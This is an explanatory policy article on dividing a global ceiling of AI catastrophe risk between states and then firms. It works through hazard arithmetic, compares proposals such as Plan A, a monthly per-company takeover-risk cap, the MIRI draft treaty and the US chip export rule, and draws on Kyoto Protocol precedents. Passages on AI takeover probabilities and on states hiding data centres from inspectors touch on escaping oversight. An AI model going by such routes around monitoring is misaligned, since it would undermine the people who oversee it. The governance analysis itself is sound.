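# Dividing a global AI risk budget between states and then between firms

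## What is a global AI risk budget, and how would it be divided at two levels?

A global AI risk budget is a ceiling on the total probability of catastrophe that all AI developers together may impose over a stated period. No such budget is in force. Regulators have long limited how much danger an aircraft or a nuclear reactor may create, and a global budget would apply the same approach to AI. It would be harder to set up in one respect, because a worldwide total has to be divided among developers who work under different governments.

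There are two main ways to divide a global AI risk budget. In a two-level allocation, states first split the budget among themselves, and each government then divides its national share among its own firms. The part that one firm may use is its firm quota. In a direct allocation, a world body assigns firm quotas without first giving states a share.

Climate policy has already divided emissions at two levels. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, set national emission limits, and governments in the European Union later gave their own factories and power stations more emission allowances than those plants needed. The choice between the two designs for AI depends largely on whether governments would be as generous to their leading AI companies.

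Any budget also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite California and New York laws that set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) for the worst harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. A risk ceiling of half a percent a year would be strict under the state laws' definition but alarmingly high under Anthropic's.

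### The budget inside one company

In AI risk management, the word "budget" has so far mostly referred to the risk allowed to a single developer. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) ask each developer to state a risk tolerance, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. They prefer to express it as probability times severity per unit of time, such as less than a given percentage chance per year of damage above a given sum. A developer can then treat the tolerance as a budget, "spend" it while building models, and divide it among capabilities. A company that wants its models to write better code might set aside a larger share for the risk of cyberattacks, which leaves less for other risks.

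Measurable thresholds then put the budget into practice. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, once a model solves 60 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, its developer must reach a level of security chosen to keep the yearly risk of large economic damage below 1 percent. If the developer cannot reach that level, it has to pause development until it can.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) uses "risk budget" for a way of choosing safeguards. Each safeguard has a cost and an estimated effect on risk, and a company may pick any combination that leaves the remaining risk socially acceptable. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) works at a smaller scale than the company, setting separate ceilings for a single AI system's data, hardware and models and adding them to get the system's budget.

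None of these ceilings limits the total risk to society from all companies together. In nuclear power, for example, the US regulator requires operators to keep the chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, according to Behrens and Özcan in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. A country with ten reactors at that limit faces about a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage each year, and a country with a hundred faces about 1 in 100, even though every reactor complies. A per-company limit likewise lets total risk grow with the number of companies.

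Some companies acknowledge the problem. Anthropic used to promise to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It has since withdrawn that unconditional promise because, it said, the overall risk depends on many developers, and if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Anterola and colleagues report that Google DeepMind also describes its framework as effective for society only if all relevant organizations provide similar protection.

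Many companies also measure *marginal* risk, the increase over some baseline. The baseline can be a competitor's model, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes. A release then passes if it is only a little more dangerous than what rivals already offer. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that absolute risk can then rise undetected across the industry. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 percent in a month, for a total rise of 10 percent.

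A global budget would close this gap by setting the worldwide total first. It would also require companies to estimate their combined risk across all categories, which they rarely do because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, company safety frameworks tend to judge each kind of risk separately and often have no rule for adding them up.

### How hazards add up

Hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Reliability engineers use the same quantity for machines and call it the failure rate. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency, compares it to the reading on a car's speedometer, which holds for this moment and may change in the next. Speed added up over a journey gives distance. In the same way, hazard added up over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of at least one catastrophe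 in that period is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. The curve bends because a later year's hazard matters only if the world has come through the earlier years. While H is small the bend hardly shows, and P is close to H itself.

The same reasoning covers several developers at once. The world avoids catastrophe only if every one of them avoids causing it, and for independent sources the chances of avoiding it multiply. Two sources with probabilities p₁ and p₂ therefore give

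1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂

Anterola and colleagues use this formula for an attacker who can enter a network by either of two routes. If each probability is 0.1 percent, the correction p₁p₂ is one in a million, so the sum of 0.2 percent is accurate enough. The correction matters more when each probability is 50 percent, because the sum is then 100 percent while the true probability is 75 percent.

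The hazards of independent sources add without correction, because multiplying e^(−H₁) by e^(−H₂) gives e^(−(H₁+H₂)). Course notes from Auburn University set this result as an exercise for the case of constant rates. This makes hazard the convenient unit for a budget, since a government can split 0.30 into three parts of 0.10 and know that the parts add back to 0.30.

In a hypothetical world with three states, A, B and C, and six developers, the global budget is 0.6 percentage points of hazard a year, and each developer has an equal quota.

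| | Share of hazard (points a year) | Developers | Quota of each | Probability over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 0.30 | 3 | 0.10 | 2.96% |
| State B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.98% |
| State C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.00% |
| World | 0.60 | 6 | 0.10 | 5.82% |

The last column assumes that everyone uses the full quota every year. For the world, ten years at 0.006 give H = 0.06, so the probability is 1 − e^(−0.06), or about 5.8 percent. The three national hazards add up to exactly the world hazard, but the three national probabilities add up to slightly more than the world probability. Over fifty years, the same ceiling would allow a probability of about 26 percent.

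These numbers are illustrative and keep the sums easy to follow, but 0.6 is not a recommended level. *Responsible Scaling*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, cites a survey of other industries in which the maximum tolerated risk of events that kill a thousand people or more ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The illustrative budget is sixty times the highest of those limits.

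### When developers share a cause

Hazards can simply be added only when their sources are independent, and AI developers are not fully independent. Suppose all six use the same training method, which has a 10 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Each developer creates 1 percentage point of hazard a year if the flaw exists and none if it doesn't. Each developer's expected hazard is then 0.10, which equals its quota, and the total is still 0.60.

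In fact, there is a 90 percent chance that the world faces no hazard from this source and a 10 percent chance that it faces 6 points a year, ten times the ceiling, while all six developers appear to comply. The probability of catastrophe over ten years is therefore 0.1 × (1 − e^(−0.6)), or about 4.5 percent. That is lower than 5.8 percent, so plain addition overstates the chance of at least one catastrophe here. It also hides how concentrated the danger is and overstates the benefit of closing one developer, which would lower the ten-year probability by about 0.9 points if the six were independent but lowers it by about 0.6 in this case.

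Model theft can cause the opposite error, leaving a risk out of every quota. Suppose a thief copies the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a developer in State A and runs the model in State B without safeguards. If the developer's estimate covers only its own use, the risk from the copy is in nobody's quota, and that risk continues even if the developer shuts down. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of weights will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. In a risk budget, that would count the risk of theft against the developer that trained the model. A treaty could instead count it against the state where the copy runs, and would need to specify which approach applies.

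Caputo and colleagues raise the possibility that systems from different companies might also interact and cause harms that nobody foresaw. Such a harm can't be assigned to a single developer. Banerjee and Raju face a smaller version of this problem inside one AI system. They acknowledge that their three parts are not independent, and they assign the interactions to the parts by convention. A world body could do something similar, or it could reserve part of the 0.6 for shared causes before dividing the rest. The example with A, B and C has no such reserve.

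### The two designs, step by step

A global AI risk budget could start from the division of roles in nuclear safety, which Behrens and Özcan describe as having three layers. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes standards, many of which are not legally binding. National regulators define the acceptable level of risk, and operators have to prove that their plants meet it. A global AI budget would also need a body that adds up the hazard from every country and compares the total with a common ceiling.

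Both designs begin with that ceiling, so someone has to define the catastrophe, choose the period and set the total. Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the risk tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, much as the US aviation authority limits catastrophic failure conditions to less than one per billion flight hours. No regulator has a mandate to do this for the whole world, so states would presumably have to agree on the 0.6 by treaty. Companies currently choose the levels themselves, as Caputo and colleagues point out.

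Under two-level allocation, the states next negotiate their national shares, here 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Each government then sets quotas for its own firms. State A gives 0.10 to each of its three developers, but it could instead give 0.20 to one and 0.05 to each of the others, because the treaty limits only the national total. Each government must also leave room for uncounted activity, meaning risky work that no firm quota covers, such as a military AI project. If State B runs a project with a hazard of 0.04, only 0.16 remains for its two firms, or 0.08 each.

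Measurement in this design is mainly a national task. Developers test their models and submit the results, a national regulator estimates each firm's hazard, and the government reports a total to the other states. An overshoot has consequences at both levels. If one developer in State A reaches 0.15 while the other two stay at 0.10, that developer answers to its own government under domestic law, and State A answers to the other states for a total of 0.35. State A can still comply by cutting the other two firms to 0.075 each. Otherwise it exceeds its share by 0.05.

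Under direct allocation, the treaty fixes the total and the world body then issues quotas of 0.10 straight to the six developers, under a single rule that applies in every country. The body measures hazard through its own inspectors or through auditors it appoints. It might fine the developer that reaches 0.15 or order it to stop training. The other five keep their 0.10, and State A is not liable for the excess, although the body would still depend on A to admit the inspectors and enforce the order. A military project has no quota unless the body counts the army as a developer.

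In the example, both designs produce the same six quotas, so on paper the world is equally safe under either. Any difference has to come from how governments, firms and the world body behave once they hold these powers. This is easiest to see in measurement. A quota of 0.10 has to mean the same in State A as in State C, but companies today do not share a scale. Anterola and colleagues found that companies' published thresholds differ in scope and wording and often rest on internal tests that outsiders cannot check. Absolute risk is also hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare, as GovAI notes. One body would make all six estimates under direct allocation, whereas under two-level allocation three national regulators would make them, each for firms whose quotas its own government had allocated.

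## Which AI proposals already divide a limit among countries or companies?

Several proposals and one short-lived US regulation set AI limits for each country or company, but none of those described here divides a fixed worldwide amount of catastrophe risk. Plan A, a proposal for an agreement led by the US and China, comes closest to dividing a limit first between countries and then between companies, but it divides robots and computing hardware, not risk. A second proposal from the same group limits risk, but it gives every company the same limit regardless of how many companies there are.

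### Plan A's national caps on robots and chips

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out Plan A in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the US and China agree to regulate AI jointly and delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040.

The plan restricts industrial growth as well as AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an overview by a contributor to the scenario, explains that unequal growth could let one economy crush another. If the US and Chinese economies started equal, but AI let the US grow by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the US economy would be about nine times as large after ten years. The countries in the agreement therefore confine AI-run industry to monitored economic zones and cap the production of robots and computing hardware, or "compute".

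In the scenario, each country has its own cap, and its government sells permits to companies that want to build robots or compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes a passage from the scenario in which the permits go to the highest bidder and companies can then trade them. The government pays the revenue to its population as a "Citizen's Dividend". In 2032 the US has a cap of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia AI chip used as a common unit), and a robot permit costs about $200,000.

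The total at any one time is fixed as the sum of the national caps, but it rises quickly. The scenario allows production to grow fourfold a year, while Rodriguez and Cox describe the plan as limiting growth to one doubling a year. Some hardware would also not be covered by the caps. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, so the plan accounts for the possibility that a state uses the other 1.5 percent for a secret military AI, which would be uncounted activity in a risk budget.

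A government can't simply give favoured companies a generous supply of permits, because they have to buy them. But it still has a strong reason to seek a larger national cap. At $200,000 each, permits for one million more robots would be worth about $200 billion.

No obvious rule would settle how to split the total between the US and China. Equal caps per person would shrink China's lead in robots. Caps in proportion to existing stocks would preserve that lead, so the US would probably reject them. For AI chips, the same rule would favour the US. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to China, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Each country could end up defending one rule for robots and the opposite rule for chips. They would also have to agree on what counts as a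 robot.

When governments in the scenario disagree about a risky way of training AI, the outcome depends on what most nations think, weighted by their bargaining power, rather than on a formula. National shares would presumably be set by the same kind of bargaining.

Plan A also limits how capable AI models may become, which is closer to a limit on risk, but the countries do not divide that limit. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the US and China raise a common limit together and by the same amount, and existing companies train their models under it in data centres that both countries can inspect. Other countries have little say, but they receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

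A country's share of the world's chips is also a poor measure of its share of the risk. A country with a billion chips and strict safeguards may create less risk than one with 100 million chips and weak safeguards. To turn Plan A's compute caps into a risk budget, someone would have to estimate the risk per chip for each developer and revise that estimate whenever the developer built a new model or changed its safeguards.

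### A monthly risk cap for each company

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) describes what the US could do before any international agreement. One option is a temporary pause. Another would require each company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave 5 percent for making models more capable, but this amount would grow as the company added chips, so the rule sets no fixed total.

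The group thinks the best option, if the government can carry it out well, is to limit risk directly. For example, a rule could require each company to create less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Existential risk here mostly means the risk that AI permanently takes control from humanity. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk over a coming period. The official figure would be a weighted average of their estimates, with each assessor's weight the same for every company.

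The AI Futures Project reached the 1 percent figure through a rough calculation. It supposes that AI developing at full speed would take 1.5 years to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at almost every mental task, with a 75 percent chance of an AI takeover during that time. Regulation might cut that chance to around 40 percent while keeping the US ahead of China. Assuming three leading companies, the group gets an average of roughly 1 percent per company per month.

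These numbers are consistent if the regulated period also lasts about eighteen months. Three companies at 0.01 a month each would then produce a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or about a 42 percent chance of takeover (1 − e^(−0.54)). But the policy is meant to slow AI down. If it stretched the period to thirty months, the same monthly cap would allow a cumulative hazard of 0.90, or a 59 percent chance of takeover.

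The group began with a total and divided it, but its suggested rule would not hold companies to that total. A company that stays at the cap for a year creates a hazard of 0.12, so three independent companies create a cumulative hazard of 0.36, or a 30 percent chance of catastrophe. Six companies create 0.72, or a 51 percent chance. A real budget would keep the total at 0.36, so doubling the number of companies to six would cut each company's quota to 0.5 percent a month.

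Even with three companies, 0.36, or 36 percentage points, is sixty times the illustrative world budget of 0.6 percentage points a year in the example with States A, B and C. The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold enormously high. It also treats 1 percent as an average and would set the monthly maximum higher, because later stages of development are likely to be riskier.

The cap would apply only to companies in the US, so foreign developers would add hazard beyond it. The group suggests that the US could tighten the cap if China adopted similar regulation and relax it if China sped up. A global ceiling would lose its purpose if each state could raise its own share whenever a rival moved faster, though this flexibility may be sensible for a country acting alone.

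The cap also requires numerical estimates of risk, which assessors do not yet produce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has assessed risks at several companies with their cooperation, but its report gives no such estimates. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable results. It also warns that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes, since bias in a judgement about risk would be hard to prove. A government could presumably also use them to help a company it favours. Rules on compute are harder to abuse in this way, because an auditor can check how a company used its chips.

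### Treaties with the same limit for everyone

A treaty can avoid having to decide each country's share by setting identical limits for all its members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of this kind from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. The US and China would lead the agreement under the same limits as other members.

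The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs:

- It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.
- Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep it in a monitored facility.

These limits apply to each training run and do not cap the total. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would break the agreement, while ten approved runs of 9 × 10²³ FLOP would comply, although together they use more than four times as much computation. This matters less for MIRI's purpose than it would for a risk budget, because Scher and colleagues want the hazard from each permitted run to be negligible. They set the ban low enough to exclude many recent models, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. If they succeed,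 the total risk stays small and countries have no need to divide it. They would need to divide it once a treaty permitted an amount of risk that several developers wanted to use.

A fixed FLOP limit also becomes looser over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a training run at the limit could therefore produce a model that would take nine times as much computation to train today. For this reason, the draft also restricts research into better training methods. A limit on hazard would not need that restriction, since an improvement that made a model more dangerous would raise its measured hazard, but hazard is much harder to measure than computation.

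Other draft agreements also appear to rely on common limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including MIRI's, in July 2026. They sorted the measures into ways to stop the misuse of monitored chips, track new chips and find hidden ones, with no category for national quotas. Four of the proposals specify compute thresholds. The level at which they would ban training ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, but each proposal sets the same level for all countries.

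This suggests but doesn't prove that none of the eight assigns national shares, because Koopmanschap and Barten studied verification and left out the design of institutions. Two of the proposals, MIRI's and a plan for a "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, include caps on chip production. Such a cap could lead to national quotas if countries had to decide who gets the chips. Other proposals would certify that whole states, instead of firms, meet common standards, but this wouldn't divide a total among them.

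The comparison also indicates how much activity a national share might miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, inspectors could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Smaller sites are harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. A government could therefore report that its firms were within their quotas while it ran a substantial project of its own.

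### Allowances for companies

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose giving allowances directly to companies, without first dividing them among countries. They want to save energy and help smaller companies compete, and their scheme does not address catastrophe. It covers inference (running a finished model for users) and leaves out training because they think capping it would harm research.

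A governing body would give each large company a free yearly allowance, A, according to the formula

A = O × B × C

O is the amount of computation that the company performs, and B is a benchmark for how much energy each unit of computation should need. C is an "assistance factor", normally 1, which the body can adjust for each company. If a company performs 100 units of computation and the benchmark is 1 unit of energy for each, it receives 100 allowances. If it needs only 80, it can sell the other 20 to a less efficient company or save them for a later year.

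Bornstein and Bedi call this a cap, but the total number of allowances, O, can grow. If every company doubles its computation and the benchmark stays the same, O doubles too. The scheme limits energy per unit of computation but not total energy use.

They do offer a proof that companies would compute less under their scheme. In their model, a company chooses an amount of computation, x, that balances better performance against a cost of a per unit. Without regulation it chooses

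x = (k / a)^(1/(k+1))

where k describes how quickly extra computation improves performance. Under the scheme, each unit that the company uses is also one that it can't sell at the market price, b. The cost per unit rises to a + b, and the company chooses

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and both costs at 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

The proof assumes the company's allowance is fixed, but the formula ties it to the company's own computation. Suppose a company exactly meets the benchmark and C is 1. Each extra unit of computation then adds enough allowance to cover that unit, so b drops out and the company goes back to 10 units. A company that needs 20 percent less energy than the benchmark gets enough allowance for 1.25 units with every unit it uses, so it gains by expanding, in this example to about 11.5 units. Bornstein and Bedi mention that the EU averages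 output over two years when it allocates emission allowances. Averaging would delay the reward for expansion but not remove it.

A risk budget with a formula like this would have the same flaw. If a developer's quota grew with its activity, the most active developers would enlarge the budget by using it.

Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away because they expect companies to move abroad if charged for them. If national governments ran the scheme, every government that wanted to keep its AI industry could make the same argument. The assistance factor would also let the governing body raise one company's allowance to keep it from leaving. A national government could use that power to protect a favored domestic AI company, even if it applied the same energy benchmark to every company.

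### The US cap on chip exports

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule that combined country caps with permissions for companies. It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips without a cap. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained largely shut out. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100 chips.

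The US decided how many chips a country could have and, instead of that country's government, which of its companies got them. Buyers applied for US export licences, which counted against the country's allocation until it ran out. The US placed no cap on itself.

Companies could also get chips outside the country caps, so a country's imports could exceed 50,000 chips. A trusted company based in the US or an allied country could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad. It had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the US and allied countries, and could place no more than 7 percent in any one other country. Because these limits were shares of the company's own total, the amount it could place abroad grew with that total. A company based in a capped country could apply for a separate allocation of up to about 320,000 chips over two years, more than six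 times its country's ordinary cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count toward the caps.

The grouping of countries also split the European Union, with ten members among the eighteen allies and the other seventeen subject to caps. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of US AI policy, argues that this fractured the EU's internal market, and that some of the caps and ratios defied market logic and could become obsolete as AI changed. But it notes that the exemptions gave the US considerable leverage, since data centre companies had to track and report where they used their chips to qualify.

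On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened US companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The caps never took effect, so they provide no evidence of how governments or companies would have behaved under them. The decision to rescind the rule does suggest that a government may abandon national caps when they hurt its own exporters and its allies resent their shares.

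### The five designs compared

Of these designs, only Plan A gives each country a share that its government then passes on to companies.

| Design | What it limits | Who receives the limit | Is the total closed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Robots and compute | Countries, which sell permits to companies | Yes at any one time, but it rises quickly |
| 1 percent monthly cap | Existential risk | Each leading US company | No, it grows with the number of companies |
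| MIRI draft treaty | Size of training runs | Everyone, with identical limits | No, it does not limit the number of permitted runs |
| Bornstein and Bedi's allowances | Energy for running models | Large AI companies | No, it grows with their computation |
| US chip export rule | Exports of AI chips | Countries, with separate permissions for companies | No, many shipments fell outside the country caps |

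## How did the Kyoto Protocol set national shares, and how did states enlarge theirs?

The Kyoto Protocol put national shares of greenhouse gas emissions into force, whereas Plan A's national caps exist only in a scenario. The treaty is part of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), and its first limits applied from 2008 to 2012. Each industrialised country that took part had an assigned amount, the total it could emit over those five years. Developing countries had no limits and the United States never ratified the treaty, so the assigned amounts covered only part of the world's emissions.

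### From a base year to an assigned amount

The treaty used a simple formula:

assigned amount = base-year emissions × negotiated percentage × 5

The Kyoto Protocol measured emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that puts several gases on one scale according to how much they warm the climate. The base year was normally 1990, but formerly communist countries could use a different one. Poland used 1988, when it emitted more than in 1990 (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, 2015).

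Governments set the percentages by bargaining, not by formula, and wrote them into an annex: 92 for the European Union, 94 for Japan, 100 for Russia, 108 for Australia and 110 for Iceland. The EU then divided its joint target among its members, so that Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent while Portugal could raise its own by 27 percent.

Iceland, for example, emitted about 3.368 million tonnes in the base year. Its target was 110 percent of that, or 3.705 million tonnes a year, which gave it an assigned amount of 18.52 million tonnes over five years. Only the five-year total counted, so Iceland could emit more in one year if it emitted less in another.

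### What a state owed, and what it could decide

The treaty bound only states and gave no assigned amounts to factories or power stations, so a company that doubled its emissions broke no international rule. By the end of the period, each state had to hold one unit for every tonne the country had emitted. A state that was short of units could buy more from other states or use credits from projects that cut emissions abroad.

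Each government chose how to meet its total. It could tax fuel, regulate factories, or leave industry alone and buy emission units with public money. The European Commission's (2001) ratification proposal required each member state to take the measures needed to meet its own level, even though the EU had a joint target.

In principle this arrangement limits favours to industry. Suppose a country has 500 units and expects its industry to emit 250 tonnes and everyone else another 250. If the government lets industry emit 300, it has to cut 50 tonnes from homes and transport or buy 50 units abroad, so others in the country bear the burden. EU governments faced this kind of choice when they wrote their national allocation plans. But if the same country starts with 600 units, the government can give industry the extra 50 without cutting emissions elsewhere or buying units. The limit on favours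 therefore depended largely on how large a total each state could obtain.

### Australia's cleared land

Australia's target let it raise emissions by 8 percent when most industrialised countries had agreed to cut theirs. Targets were calculated from base-year emissions, which normally covered energy, industry, farming and waste but not forests or changes in land use. Australia also benefited from the last sentence of Article 3.7 of the treaty, which required countries whose land use and forests were a net source of emissions in 1990 to add their 1990 emissions from land-use change to the base year.

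Australia had cleared a lot of land in 1990, and the rate had fallen by the time of the Kyoto conference. A made-up example shows why that mattered. In 1990, a country emits 100 tonnes from clearing land and 400 from the rest of its economy, such as power stations and factories. If its target is 108 percent of its 1990 emissions, including those from clearing, it may emit 540 tonnes a year. If clearing has since fallen to 50 tonnes, the rest of the economy may emit 490, which is 22.5 percent more than in 1990, although the national target is only 8 percent above the 1990 level.

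The clause was reasonable in one respect. The treaty also counted emissions from deforestation during 2008–12, so a base year that left out clearing would have counted it against Australia in those years but not in its starting figure. Australia gained an advantage because clearing was heavy in the base year. Countries whose forests absorbed more carbon than their land released did not get the addition, even if they also cleared land. UNFCCC's *Land use, land-use change and forestry* (2001), a decision from the Marrakesh climate conference, later gave them a different concession by letting them offset net losses from deforestation with growth in managed forests, up to 9 million tonnes of carbon a year.

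### Iceland's smelters

Iceland was such a small country that one new aluminium plant could noticeably increase its emissions. It raised this problem during the treaty negotiations, and *Impacts of single projects on emissions in the commitment period* (UNFCCC, 1998) records that it was answering EU questions about its proposal in November 1998. Iceland joined the treaty in May 2002, after governments adopted the exception it wanted at Marrakesh in 2001.

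Under UNFCCC's *Impact of single projects on emissions in the commitment period* (2001), a country could leave certain industrial carbon dioxide out of its national total under these conditions:

- The country had produced less than 0.05 percent of industrialised countries' carbon dioxide in 1990.
- The emissions came from a plant built or expanded since 1990 that added more than 5 percent to the country's 1990 carbon dioxide in at least one year.
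- The plant used renewable energy and the best available technology.
- The country left out no more than 1.6 million tonnes a year on average, and only as much as it needed to stay within its assigned amount.

The decision does not name Iceland, but few other countries could have met its conditions. Norway, which also smelts aluminium with hydropower, was too large to qualify. The ceiling of 1.6 million tonnes was generous, at about three-quarters of Iceland's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. But Iceland could not sell the room it gained, because the decision barred countries from trading the excluded emissions.

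Three aluminium plants and one ferrosilicon plant qualified. *Iceland's emissions for the Kyoto CP1*, a letter from the Government of Iceland, gives the final account and explains how the country complied.

| Iceland, 2008–12 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Assigned amount | 18.52 |
| Credits for forests and land | 1.54 |
| Total units available, as reported | 20.10 |
| Emissions | 23.36 |
| Heavy-industry emissions left out | 3.26 |

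(The first two rows add up to about 0.03 million less than the reported total, and the letter does not explain the difference.)

Iceland's emissions averaged 39 percent above the base year, yet it met a target of 10 percent above by leaving some emissions out of its total. Iceland first counted 6.08 million tonnes as eligible to be left out. UN reviewers disallowed 0.17 million of this because it came from improvements to old production lines instead of new ones, but this didn't affect compliance because Iceland needed to leave out only 3.26 million.

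The Government of Iceland defends the exception on climate grounds. It points out that coal supplies about half the power for aluminium smelting worldwide. It estimates that the four plants avoided 19.1 million tonnes of emissions over five years compared with plants running on efficient gas power. If the smelters would otherwise have gone to a country that burns coal, Iceland may well be right. A government with a leading AI developer could similarly argue for extra quota on the grounds that the work would otherwise move to a country with weaker safeguards. Such claims are hard to check because they depend on what would have happened elsewhere.

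### Russia's forest credit

The Marrakesh conference also decided how much credit each country could claim for carbon absorbed by managed forests. The UNFCCC decision describes a general method that discounted forest growth by 85 percent, to exclude growth that people had not caused, and applied a cap of 3 percent. But negotiators also considered "national circumstances", including how much effort a country needed to meet its target. The resulting limits included zero for Australia, 1.24 million tonnes of carbon a year for Germany and 13 million for Japan.

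The table set Russia's limit at 17.63 million tonnes, but a footnote replaced that figure with 33 million. The increase came in at least two steps. UNFCCC's *Forest management activities under Article 3.4 of the Kyoto Protocol*, a draft dated 9 November 2001, set the limit at 25 million, and a version dated the next day set it at 33 million. Both drafts describe the new figure as the correction of an error, after a submission by Russia.

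A second correction within a day looks more like bargaining than the repair of an error, although forest data can contain errors and the rules allowed any country to ask for a new limit based on its own data. Russia was also in a strong position to bargain, because the treaty could take effect only if countries responsible for 55 percent of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. After the United States refused, the others could not reach that level without Russia.

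A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the increase from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon was equivalent to up to 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 282 million over the period. Russia did not need the increase to comply, because its emissions were already far below its assigned amount. The extra units were useful mainly to sell or to save for later years.

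### Surpluses after the Soviet collapse

Russia agreed to keep its emissions at the 1990 level, but its economy had contracted so much since then that its emissions were 39 percent lower by the time it signed the treaty. Its target was therefore about 64 percent above its actual emissions. Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that Russia ended the period with 5.7 billion spare units, about a third of its assigned amount. Ukraine had more than 2.5 billion, over half of its assigned amount. Across all countries, the surplus reached 13 billion units. Negotiators called it "hot air" because a country could sell the units without doing anything to cut emissions.

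These surpluses have a different origin from the Icelandic and Russian forest provisions. They came from an unplanned economic collapse and a formula that multiplied genuine 1990 emissions by an agreed percentage, so Russia and Ukraine did not need to misreport anything. Governments chose the percentage when the contraction was well under way and visible in the figures, and they deliberately let Russia and Ukraine keep the difference. Kollmuss and colleagues attribute most of the 13 billion to weak targets.

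A base year that no longer described the economy accidentally added far more room for emissions than negotiators later obtained. Russia's extra forest credit was worth at most 5 percent of its surplus, and Iceland's exception was smaller still. AI activity changes much faster than national emissions did in the 1990s, so a national share based on past activity could become too large or too small within a year or two.

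### The reserve and the 1.3-tonne deduction

Because states could trade units, a state might sell too many and have too few left to cover its own emissions. To limit this, the treaty's rules made each state keep a reserve of 90 percent of its assigned amount or five times the emissions in its most recently reviewed annual inventory, whichever was lower.

A state with 500 units and emissions of 100 a year had to keep 450 units, so it could sell 50. If it emitted only 42 a year, it had to keep five times that amount, or 210, and could sell 290. The second case resembles Ukraine, whose emissions in 2008–12 averaged 42 percent of the 1990 level. The reserve protected buyers and the common total from a seller that ran short of units, but a state with surplus units, known as "hot air", could still sell almost all of them.

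Under the compliance rules agreed at Marrakesh, a state lost 1.3 tonnes from its next assigned amount for each tonne it emitted beyond its units. It also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance, and it could no longer sell units. If a state with 500 units emitted 520 tonnes and bought nothing, it would start the next period with 26 fewer units. Over five years, the extra 30 percent is equivalent to interest of about 5.4 percent a year.

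A state that expected to lose 26 units could try to offset the deduction by asking for a higher target in the next negotiation, or avoid it by declining to take a target at all. Article 18 of the treaty required an amendment for any penalty with binding consequences, but governments adopted the deduction by an ordinary decision. Governments agreed the targets for the second period at Doha in 2012, but the amendment containing them only took effect on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended (UNFCCC, 2022).

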